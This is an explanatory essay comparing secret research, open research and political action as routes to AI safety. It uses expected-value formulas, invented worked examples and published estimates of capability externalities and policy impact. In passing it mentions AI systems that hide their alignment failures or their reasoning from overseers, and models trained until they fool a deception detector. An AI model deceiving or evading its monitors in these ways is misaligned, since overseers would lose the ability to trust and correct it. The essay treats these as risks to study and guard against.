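# Choosing between secret research, open research and political action in AI safety

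## What are the secret, open and political routes to AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, such as a system that escapes human control or one that helps someone build a biological weapon. Much of the work concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Other work develops ways to test and monitor systems whose alignment nobody can yet prove. Some of this research happens inside the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some in universities, nonprofits and government institutes. AI safety also includes political efforts to change the rules those companies work under.

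Someone who wants to contribute to AI safety can take one of three broad routes. Secret research is safety research whose results stay within a chosen group unless someone decides to release them. Open research is safety research published for anyone to read and use. Political action is work to influence laws, treaties, elections or public opinion about AI, publicly or quietly.

The three routes differ in who sees the work and who must change their behaviour before risk falls. Secret research is shared with a few people and needs to influence only those who build the system that matters, who may be the same people. Anyone can read open research, including criminals and reckless competitors, and it reduces risk when engineers the author may never meet apply it. Political action must first persuade legislators, regulators and voters, few of whom will ever train a model. Developers then change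 course because the law or the public leaves them little choice.

### How each route lowers risk

All three routes reduce risk indirectly. In its summary of Michael Dickens's review of the field, the think tank Rethink Priorities says that technical and policy research reduces risk only when governments and AI companies adopt what the research recommends.

On the secret route, a group discovers something useful, such as a training method that stops a model from deceiving its overseers, and keeps it from leaking. The group then either builds the decisive system itself (the first system so capable that nobody could undo its failure) or gives the method to whoever does, early enough for them to use it. Those developers have to trust a result that few outsiders have checked. Success depends mostly on this handover, because a group with neither a frontier model nor a standing contact at a frontier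 company can do excellent research and have no effect.

The group also cannot know in advance which company will build the decisive system, so a private channel to one company is a bet on that company. That bet looks poor while the companies are close together, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The bet would look better if one developer pulled clearly ahead and listened to the group.

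Publication largely removes the handover problem, but developers still have to adopt the result. They must notice it among thousands of others, decide that it is worth the added expense or lost speed, make it work on models far larger than the author's, and keep using it when a competitor doesn't. The developer least likely to do this may be the one whose system goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how adoption can happen anyway, through a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. His account is hardly neutral, since he runs one of the competing companies. He also concedes that the strategy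 works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the field.

The political route has the most steps. Campaigners must persuade enough legislators to pass a rule, the rule must survive court challenges and attempts to override it with later laws, and an agency with enough staff and technical knowledge must enforce it. The rule must also affect the risk of catastrophe. Dickens would like to see policy proposals with a causal arrow from "this regulation gets passed" to "we survive", and plenty of worthwhile AI bills would fail that test.

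A bill in Utah shows how early the political route can fail. HB 286 covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would have required the largest of them to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader opposing it outright, and the bill got no further (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

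Winning next time might not be enough, because the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new duties of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors outlined a rewrite on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. So Fiefia has to win over his own legislature and then hope that Congress leaves the result in place before any regulator can start a case.

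### Where the routes overlap

Research can start private and become public later. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, while it watched for misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute made non-disclosure its default in 2018, and the London company Conjecture later wrote its own secrecy policy, but both allowed results to be released case by case. A researcher can also take a middle course by sharing a result with a few trusted colleagues, publishing it without drawing attention to it, or publishing the conclusion but withholding the details.

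A recent example of that last option is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Because both reasons support the same redactions, an outsider can't tell how much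 of the secrecy served safety and how much served the business.

Political action can be just as hard to see. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The letter against Utah's bill went to a single state senator. Both efforts opposed restrictions on AI, but people who want tighter rules can use the same methods. Two of Dickens's four top project ideas are talking to policymakers about extreme AI risks and drafting legislation, both of which can be done privately.

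Research can also improve safety by influencing politics. Part of McCandlish's case for the METR assessment was that policymakers struggle to learn how fast AI is progressing inside the companies. Such a measurement could lower risk by shaping a law, even if it never changes how anyone trains a model. Anthropic uses all three routes, since it publishes safety techniques, withholds other findings, and has a chief executive who proposes legislation. The three categories therefore describe pieces of work at a given moment better than they describe people or organisations.

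### Secret safety research and secret AI

Keeping a safety method private withholds a tool from other people. Building a powerful AI system in secret is a separate choice, and it keeps people from knowing about the danger. A company could publish all its safety techniques while hiding its strongest model, or tell the public exactly what that model can do while keeping one technique private.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against building artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. If a company trains one in secret, he argued, only a few dozen people will check whether it is aligned, and a similarly tiny group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.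 Some alignment failures lead a system to hide them, so missing one could be catastrophic. If the system is aligned, the same tiny group will hold unprecedented power. Kokotajlo once opposed openness for fear of a race, but came to think that rivals would race regardless and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He now wants companies to disclose capabilities and safety arguments and to let outside scientists study the latest models, while keeping the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from terrorists.

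On the forum LessWrong, where *Training AGI in Secret* also appeared, one commenter replied that openness would not spread power. The commenter argued that whoever sets the system's goals would hold the power either way, whether that was the developers or a president who took control from them, and that no existing process could give humanity as a whole a real say. This reply weakens Kokotajlo's argument about power much more than his argument about checking. The checking argument also applies to secret safety research, since a method that few people have examined is likelier to contain an unnoticed flaw. The worry about power mostly doesn't apply there, because an unpublished paper on how to read a model's internal states would be of little use for seizing a country.

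His distinction has since come to matter in practice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Six days earlier Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing the US outlet Axios, described a debate among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future frontier models inside the companies. Outside scientists can study such models only if the company gives them access. This isn't secrecy in Kokotajlo's full sense, though, because the public knows that the models exist.

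### Why the choice is pressing in late 2026

AI development appears to be speeding up. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. WPXI reported that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, so companies can still choose to slow down.

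The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, and Lau and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act as still under revision. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), with Democrats about to control Congress after the November elections and a Republican in the White House.

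Faster AI progress leaves less time for any of these routes to work. Dickens argues that this weakens the case for research in particular, because research is most useful over long periods. But Congress is still working out the text of its frontier AI bills, so people who want to influence them have an opportunity that may not last.

### Terms for comparing the routes

Suppose a researcher has found a way to detect when a model is hiding its real reasons from its overseers. She can keep the detector private, publish it, or use it to argue to legislators that they should require testing. The figures that follow are invented.

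Her baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe if she does nothing, say 10%. Her probability of success is the chance that the detector works and the right developers use it in time, say 5%. The payoff is how much her success would reduce the baseline risk. If using the detector would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, the payoff is one percentage point. The payoff can't exceed the baseline risk, so here it is at most ten percentage points.

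The counterfactual effect of her work is the difference between what happens with it and "what would have happened without her". If another team would have published the same detector two months later, her payoff is only the value of having it two months earlier. Amodei relies on a similar comparison when he writes that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI relative to a world in which it didn't exist. The claim may be true, but nobody can observe that other world, and every estimate of payoff has the same problem.

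Downside risk is the chance that the work makes a catastrophe more likely, together with the size of that harm. Developers might train their models against the detector until the models learn to fool it, and then wrongly trust the detector when it finds no problem. Political work also carries downside risk. Dickens believes that campaigners who stressed how important AI would be ended up encouraging people to build it.

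A capability externality occurs when safety research unintentionally helps make AI systems more powerful. Engineers might use the detector to find and fix faults in a model's reasoning, and end up with a model that is better at everything, including the things that worried the researcher. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. For example, McCandlish feared that METR's unredacted evidence would give Anthropic's competitors a roadmap. Secrecy protects against information hazards but does less about capability externalities, because a company that keeps the detector to itself can still use it to build a stronger model.

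## How does expected value compare the three routes?

Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying £100, and otherwise pays nothing, has an expected value of £10. The researcher with the detector can do the same calculation for her choices, counting changes in the probability of an AI catastrophe instead of pounds.

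She starts with the good outcome. If p is her probability of success and B is her payoff, success contributes p × B on average. With the invented figures from her example, a 5% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 percentage points. Next she takes the downside risk. If q is the chance of harm and H is its size, harm costs q × H on average. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives the value of the choice:

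V = pB − qH

Suppose q is 2% and H is half a percentage point (both numbers are also invented). The expected harm is then 0.01 percentage points and V is 0.04 percentage points, so on average her work lowers the risk from 10% to 9.96%.

Doing nothing is a fourth option. Its value is 0 because B and H both measure changes from the baseline risk, so a route with a negative V is worse than staying out of the field. Using 0 makes all three routes look slightly better than they are, since someone who skips AI safety can do other good with the time. The formula also leaves out the time and money each route takes, so a fair comparison requires equal amounts of both.

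The two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. Most work neither succeeds nor does harm, and the formula counts those cases as 0. Some work does both, as when a successful detector also advances AI capabilities, and the formula then counts both the benefit and the harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes assigning zero value to failed work. Commenting on Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), he argued that it is very hard to end up neutral, because even nonsense draws attention away from better work. If he is right, each failure does a little harm, which adds up when most attempts fail. With a 5% chance of success, a loss of about a twentieth of B per failure would cancel the whole expected benefit. Secret research should cause the least distraction, because few people see it.

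### When secret research beats open research

Write the secret route's quantities with a small s and the open route's with a small o. Secret research is the better choice when

pₛBₛ − qₛHₛ > pₒBₒ − qₒHₒ

Moving the harms to one side and the benefits to the other gives

qₒHₒ − qₛHₛ > pₒBₒ − pₛBₛ

The left side is the expected harm the researcher avoids by keeping her work private, and the right side is the expected benefit she gives up. Secrecy is better when the left side is larger.

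The condition becomes simpler if B and H are the same on both routes, as they might be when she is deciding what to do with one particular finding. Suppose publication adds three percentage points to the chance of success and nine to the chance of harm. Secrecy then has the higher expected value whenever H is more than a third of B, so she can decide by estimating the ratio of H to B without knowing the size of either.

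### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units. A unit could represent a hundredth of a percentage point of catastrophe risk. Successful research is worth 50 units whether or not its author publishes it, a successful law is worth 100, and harm subtracts 20 on every route.

| Route | p | B | q | H | Expected benefit (pB) | Expected harm (qH) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
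| Secret research | 2% | 50 | 1% | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Open research | 5% | 50 | 10% | 20 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Political action | 4% | 100 | 15% | 20 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Doing nothing | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Political action has the highest expected value, with secret research close behind. Secret research ranks above open research because publication adds 1.8 units of expected harm and only 1.5 of expected benefit.

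Now suppose someone accepts every chance of success and every payoff in the table but thinks the harms are larger or smaller. The harm multiplier, k, scales all of them at once. It makes no difference whether k applies to the chance of harm or to its size, because only their product enters the formula. The values become:

- secret research: 1 − 0.2k
- open research: 2.5 − 2k
- political action: 4 − 3k

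| Harm multiplier (k) | Secret research | Open research | Political action | Doing nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Political action |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | Political action |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0 | Secret research |

Secret research overtakes open research when 1 − 0.2k = 2.5 − 2k, at k = 0.83, and overtakes political action at k = 1.07. Open research becomes worse than doing nothing at k = 1.25 and worse than political action at k = 1.33, but secret research stays better than doing nothing until k = 5.

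Two people who agree about every p and every B can still rank the routes differently because they disagree about the harms. Someone who thinks the harms are 20% smaller than in the first table would rank secret research last, while someone who thinks they are 10% larger would rank it first. If they argue only about which route is most likely to work, they may never discover this.

Political action is so sensitive here because its expected harm is three quarters of its expected benefit, which leaves only a small difference between them. For secret research, the harm is a fifth of the benefit. Raising the political q from 15% to 16%, or lowering the political p from 4% to 3.8%, would give the two routes the same expected value. Small disagreements about the chance of success can therefore change the ranking too.

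A single multiplier also assumes that anyone who worries more about one route's harms worries more about them all, which isn't true of many people. Someone who fears that criminals will use published research, but doesn't fear a political backlash, would raise only the open route's q and leave political action in first place. Secret research's good result depends heavily on its invented 1% chance of harm. At 5%, secret research would be worth exactly as much as doing nothing.

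### What would have happened anyway

Both p and B must be counterfactual. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing without a campaigner's help and a 64% chance with it, her p is 4%, even though the bill will probably pass.

Research needs the same adjustment. If there is a 40% chance that another team would publish an equally good result in time, the researcher who takes the open route in the example makes a difference in only 60% of her successes, so her expected benefit falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If her expected harm stays at 2.0, V drops to −0.5.

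But the other team's paper might also have helped reckless developers. If it would have done the same damage, her expected harm also falls by 40%, to 1.2, and V is 0.3. A researcher who adjusts only the benefit can wrongly reject useful work. If she adjusts only the harm, on the grounds that the dangerous part "would have come out anyway", V rises to 1.3, more than any route in the original table. She should also make each adjustment only once. If p already means the chance that her work changes what happens, she shouldn't reduce B for the same reason.

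How likely someone else is to do the work depends partly on whether it is theoretical or empirical. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical safety research would plausibly not get done otherwise, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual effect. That seems reasonable where companies need the empirical work for their own products, but it doesn't settle whether the theoretical work would be useful to those companies.

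Hazem assumes that a new safety researcher makes 30% as much difference as the work they do, and calls the figure a judgment call. The supporting evidence is that applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this gap as a sign that newcomers aren't fully replaceable. It could equally mean that good applicants are competing for too few jobs, which would make each of them easier to replace.

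### Why the chance of success and the payoff belong together

Estimating p requires first deciding what counts as success. A law that makes companies report safety incidents has a better chance of passing than a treaty that stops the training of dangerous models, but it would probably reduce risk by less. An advocate who takes p from the reporting law and B from the treaty will overestimate the expected value of each.

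Even after someone has defined success, multiplying the average p by the average B can give the wrong expected benefit, because the same unknown fact can affect both. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, the researcher has an 8% chance of success but a payoff of only 20, since other people would probably solve the problem without her. If it's hard, her chance is 2% and her payoff is 80. Her average p is 5% and her average B is 50, the same as the open route's figures, and multiplying them gives 2.5. But pB is 1.6 in both cases, so the expected benefit is actually 1.6. Since the expected harm is 2.0, open research is worse than doing nothing, whereas multiplying the averages made it look better.

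In politics, multiplying the averages can instead understate the expected benefit. Suppose a frightening AI accident has a 50% chance of happening and would make a law both stronger and more likely to pass. With the accident, p is 7% and B is 150; without it, p is 1% and B is 50. The averages are still 4% and 100, as in the worked example, and multiplying them gives 4, but the expected benefit is 5.5. These figures are also invented, but a campaigner who expects such an accident has reason to prepare a bill before it happens.

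Rethink Priorities acknowledges this weakness in its cost-effectiveness model, a software tool that compares charitable projects. The tool draws 150,000 random samples of each uncertain input, independently of the other inputs. The think tank says the omitted correlations could reverse the comparisons between causes.

### Published estimates

Several people have published estimates of this form. None of the ones described here separates secret from open research, and most leave out harm.

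Rethink Priorities does include harm in its 2023 analysis of twelve hypothetical projects that each spend $100 million on reducing existential risk. Existential risks, of which AI is one, threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For each project, the analysis multiplies the chance of having any effect by the chance that the effect is good, which gives p, the chance that the project succeeds. It then sets how much risk the project removes if it succeeds, and how large the harm is by comparison if it backfires.

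Two of the projects differ only in the chance that an effect is good. When that chance is 55%, p is about 50% and q about 41%, and the project removes an average of 0.8 basis points of risk per billion dollars. At 90%, p rises to 81%, q falls to 9%, and the average doubles to 1.6. The comparison shows how much a project can gain from becoming less likely to do harm, even without becoming more powerful. The think tank chose these percentages to see what would follow from them, so they aren't evidence about how often real projects do harm.

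Another pair of projects have almost the same expected value, averaging 7.2 and 6.9 basis points removed per billion dollars. The first has an 81% chance of helping and removes 5 to 15 basis points when it does. The second has an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of doing harm, but removes 50 to 150 when it works. Someone using a more cautious decision rule might see a larger difference between them.

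Rethink Priorities' software also has default figures for a small project on AI misalignment, which a commenter quotes under Hazem's post. The project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect has a 70% chance of being good. A bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. That makes p about 2.5%, q about 1.1% and H equal to 0.3B. Harms would have to be almost eight times larger before the project became worse than doing nothing, so these defaults are much more favourable than the invented figures for open research and political action. Users can change the defaults, and Rethink Priorities doesn't present them as findings.

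*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) gives the whole field a 50% chance of reducing extinction risk by 5 percentage points. Divided among 2,500 researchers, that is an expected reduction of about 1 in 100,000 each. The post's deliberately low estimate assumes a 1% chance of a one-point reduction and 10,000 researchers, which gives 1 in 100 million each. The author expects some people's work to be net negative but subtracts nothing for it, and gives no figure for governance or advocacy.

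Dividing by the number of researchers gives an average, which overstates what a newcomer adds if earlier researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. Hazem avoids this by assuming that each doubling of total research effort so far cuts the risk by 5%, so each extra researcher adds a little less than the one before. With a baseline risk of 0.75%, Hazem estimates that a safety career is equivalent to giving $5.1 million a year to the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell.

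The post credited that 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026 one of the group's members pointed out that its estimate had been 25%. In Hazem's model the payoff is proportional to the baseline risk, so this correction alone would make the payoff about 33 times larger. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

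Dickens commented that the biggest thing missing was the possibility of harm. Hazem proposed assuming a 90% chance that doubling the effort cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, which gives an expected cut of 8%. Harm hardly matters at those odds, but nobody in the exchange had evidence for them. Dickens wanted newcomers to explain why past safety work did harm before they adjusted any inputs.

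For political action, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) estimates the effect of donating to one congressional campaign. Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to follow safety plans and report incidents. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose his primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the advertising cost of each extra vote at $300. Spending $300,000 to gain 1,000 votes would therefore add 1.6 percentage points to his chance of winning, or one point per $187,500. Neyman thought that money given on the campaign's first day was worth 2.5 times as much, because it would attract endorsements and other donors. After a 10% allowance for extra spending by opponents, his estimate was $85,000 per point.

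Neyman estimates the payoff by multiplying four factors. He thinks wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would change existential risk by about 5 percentage points. He attributes 10% of those decisions to Congress, supposes that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubles the result for higher offices that Bores might later hold. By this estimate, electing Bores would reduce existential risk by 1 in 5,000, or two basis points. An $85,000 donation has a p of 1%, so its expected benefit is a reduction of 1 in 500,000.

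Dickens's *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025) rebuilt the election half of the model and found it reasonable but less certain than Neyman had suggested. Neyman's 50% interval was $40,000 to $170,000 per point, while Dickens's was $36,000 to $380,000, mostly because the cost of winning a vote is so uncertain. Dickens also suspected that the 10% allowance for opponents was too low. He considered the step from winning an election to preventing extinction much harder to estimate and did not attempt it. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Neyman thought a very close race was more likely than he had before, but his estimate of each dollar's effect had fallen, which fits his view that early money matters most.

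Neyman's calculation accounts for opponents by lowering the chance that Bores wins, but it omits the chance that his winning makes AI policy worse. If that chance were one in four, and the harm as large as the hoped-for benefit, the expected value of electing him would halve.

At Neyman's rate, a billion dollars would reduce risk by about 235 basis points. That is more than 30 times the best result among the projects Rethink Priorities considered possible, and Rethink Priorities called projects averaging 55 basis points or more implausible. Some gap is expected, because no congressional campaign could use a billion dollars and the best small opportunities should achieve more per dollar than a typical large one. But a gap this wide suggests that some of Neyman's factors are too generous. Halving three of them would cut the estimate by a factor of eight.

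Neyman also compared the routes directly, and preferred the campaign to every technical safety donation he knew of. This was partly because wealthy donors had already funded much of the best research, and partly because he expected Bores, if elected to Congress, to bring about $50 million a year in extra funding for technical safety work. Part of the campaign's expected benefit therefore depended on the value of that research. If the research did more harm than good, the extra funding would count against the campaign.

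## How much harm can open safety research do?

In the invented example, open research had an expected benefit of 2.5 units and an expected harm of 2.0. Alignment researchers disagree about how realistic this ratio is. Some put the harm at a few per cent of the benefit, while others want their colleagues to stop publishing altogether. They argue mostly about capability externalities, but open research can also help criminals, and a company may respond to a safety result by releasing a system it would otherwise have held back.

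### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimated the capability externality in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023). He multiplied three factors, which he called A, B and C. Since B already means payoff here, the letters below are different:

- f is the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
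- x is the spillover: how much safety researchers who ignore capability externalities speed up capabilities, compared with what they would do by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- m is how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

Suppose f is 10%. While safety researchers produce a month of safety progress, they bring capabilities forward by 10% × 10% = 1% of a month, or about seven hours. Each of those hours does as much harm as ten hours of safety progress do good, so the harm is 10% of the benefit. If f is 1%, the harm is 1% of the benefit. In general,

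harm ÷ benefit = f × x × m

With a ratio of 10%, the open route's expected harm in the invented example would fall from 2.0 to 0.25, and its value would rise from 0.5 to 2.25, more than twice that of political action. This calculation leaves out misuse and every other kind of harm, but a low enough externality would clearly reverse the ranking.

Christiano's personal estimate was nearer 1%. He had treated safety research as only a tenth of everything that makes AI safer, but capabilities research as the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. He thought capabilities research's share was below 30%, because computing hardware, experience with products and a growing workforce matter too. He also thought avoiding risky topics sets safety research back a lot, because researchers who abandon 30% of safety topics crowd into the rest. He guessed this was at least two to four times worse than cutting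 all safety work evenly.

Many safety researchers disagree with him about the spillover. By Christiano's account they put it nearer 100%, and for good alignment work nearer 1,000%, which would mean that a safety researcher helps capabilities ten times as much as someone who is trying to. With m at 10, the ratio of harm to benefit becomes:

| Spillover (x) | Safety researchers are 1% of the field | Safety researchers are 10% of the field |
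|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

One commenter's reason for taking even the highest spillover seriously was that people who worry about AGI are unusually good at picturing it and look for more interesting designs than ever larger models. Christiano replied that such ideas have mostly been irrelevant to progress, because the field persistently overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on scale. He expected that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, since researchers get in each other's way and computing power limits what they can do.

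The value of m is harder to defend, and it changes over time. Christiano expected it to rise as the rest of the world began preparing for AI, because acceleration would then cut short a larger amount of useful work. He wrote this in 2023, before Congress began drafting frontier AI laws. If m were now 30, his upper estimate would be 30% instead of 10%.

He also argued for a lower m. Progress now uses up easy gains that someone would have made later, so a year of acceleration today might bring powerful AI only half a year closer. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back near the end, when safety researchers can study more dangerous models and governments are more attentive. If time near the end is worth twice as much, the gain cancels the loss. Christiano still thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful, but less harmful than it looked.

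*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues the opposite, that small gains compound into large ones. A commenter pointed out that under steady exponential growth, the time gained stays constant. If capabilities double every year, a paper that adds 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days. The compounding argument works only if something else changes too, such as a demonstration so impressive that investors put in money years earlier than they otherwise would.

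Average harm can also be low even when a few papers are very harmful. Suppose all safety papers do equal good, but one in a hundred does all the harm. If total harm is 10% of total benefit, that one paper does ten times as much harm as good. So even if Christiano is right about the field as a whole, a particular researcher could still be wrong to publish.

### The dispute over human feedback

Critics of Christiano's estimate often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Safety researchers, including Christiano, did much of the early work on RLHF. An alignment team at OpenAI then used it for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. The critics say this work led to ChatGPT being released much earlier, which made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars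 into AI.

Christiano answered that RLHF had contributed little to companies' profits so far. He argued that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other developers would have come up with RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He blamed the excitement over ChatGPT on OpenAI's decision to offer it free to the public, and said Anthropic had trained a very similar system long before and used it for research without attracting attention.

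*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the claim that others would soon have done the same work. Few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, and they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them could have gone unused for years.

Neither side gave a number for how much sooner ChatGPT arrived because of RLHF, and Christiano was partly defending his own work. Anthropic's restraint supports his view that a company can use such a method without starting a race. But an open researcher doesn't control what companies do with her method, so she has to include their likely release decisions when she estimates its expected harm. RLHF is good evidence that one line of safety research can become commercially important, but much weaker evidence about the average paper, which is what x measures.

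Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, wanted his colleagues to choose work with as little effect on capabilities as possible. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends measuring how much a new method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. One example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the safety score just by building a better model. The paper recommends methods that improve detection without much change in accuracy.

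They apply the same reasoning to truthfulness, which combines accuracy, well-judged confidence, and honesty about what the model internally represents as true. Greater accuracy makes a model more capable in general, so they would have safety researchers work on the other two. RLHF does poorly by this standard when it trains a model on users' preferences across many tasks, because users prefer smarter models and the training therefore also increases general capability.

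Christiano thought that even honesty research had large commercial effects, since models' confident false statements keep companies from using AI in many products. Hendrycks replied that making a product more valuable does far less to hasten dangerous AI than making a model more capable. They also disagreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Christiano thought it often helped capabilities, whereas Hendrycks couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability research.

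The test that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose would detect a safety method that directly makes a model smarter. It would not detect extra investment, or a paper that leaves one model's scores unchanged but gives other engineers an idea for a better design. A good result on the test therefore gives a lower bound on the externality.

### When does a single paper help?

A commenter on a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a test for whether to publish a finished paper. Suppose the decisive AI system arrives once the world has done a certain amount of capabilities research, and is safe only if the world has also done enough alignment research by then. The paper adds *a* units of alignment research and *c* units of capabilities research, where a unit is the amount of research that a given amount of labour produces. Everyone else produces *R* units of alignment research for each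 unit of capabilities research.

Let T be the amount of capabilities research still missing. Without the paper, the world produces RT units of alignment before the system arrives. With it, the world has only T − c units of capabilities to go, so it produces R(T − c) units of alignment and gets another a from the paper. The paper therefore changes the final amount of alignment by

a − Rc

which is positive when a/c is greater than R.

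In an invented example where T is 1,000 and R is 0.05, the world will produce 50 units of alignment in time. A paper with 2 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities raises the total to 51.5, because the paper adds 2 units and the rest of the world produces 0.5 fewer. The paper helps even though it contributes five times as much to capabilities as to alignment. If it contributed 100 units to capabilities, the total would fall to 47.

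Even the good paper makes a difference only if a safe system needs between 50 and 51.5 units. The world will succeed without the paper if the system needs 30, and will fail even with it if the system needs 80. R is small because so much AI research has nothing to do with safety, so almost any safety paper passes this test.

The researcher in this example knows R but not how much alignment is needed. The rule is stricter if she knows how much is needed but not R. Suppose she is sure that a safe system needs 300 units of alignment, but can't predict how the world will divide its future research. Without her paper, the world succeeds if R is at least 300/1,000, or 0.300. With it, the world needs 298 more units of alignment and has 990 units of capabilities to go, so the same paper makes success slightly harder by raising the minimum R to 298/990, or about 0.301.

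Under this rule, a/c must exceed the ratio of missing alignment to missing capabilities, which means a paper must supply a larger fraction of the missing alignment than of the missing capabilities. This paper supplies 0.67% of the alignment and 1% of the capabilities, so it fails the test.

The strict rule suits someone who expects the present course to fail and hopes for a large change, such as a treaty that moves money from capabilities to safety. Any capabilities progress she adds leaves less time for that change. The lenient rule suits someone who expects research to continue roughly as it is and thinks the outcome will be close. Two people could agree on a and c and still disagree about publishing because one is more hopeful about political change.

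Both rules assume that a unit of alignment progress is worth the same whoever makes it and whatever other progress exists. That is roughly true if safety consists of many separate problems, each of which somebody has to solve. It is false if a method needs ten parts and nine of them are useless without the tenth. Wentworth doubted that improving the ratio of alignment to capabilities was enough to avoid catastrophe, though he thought someone might find a better version of the idea.

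### Does anyone read safety research?

Wentworth's reason for publishing most theoretical work was that "nobody cares". The typical paper gets almost no citations, and many people who do cite it haven't read it properly. Most theoretical ideas fail in practice, and even a good one takes months to apply, so engineers sensibly wait for an impressive demonstration before paying attention. An obscure theorist's work can therefore stay almost private even after it is published.

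His conditions were that the researcher not produce such a demonstration, not be well known outside alignment, and not publish anything that would directly advance capabilities by a lot. She also had to stay obscure, because people who admired her later work might go back and read her earlier papers.

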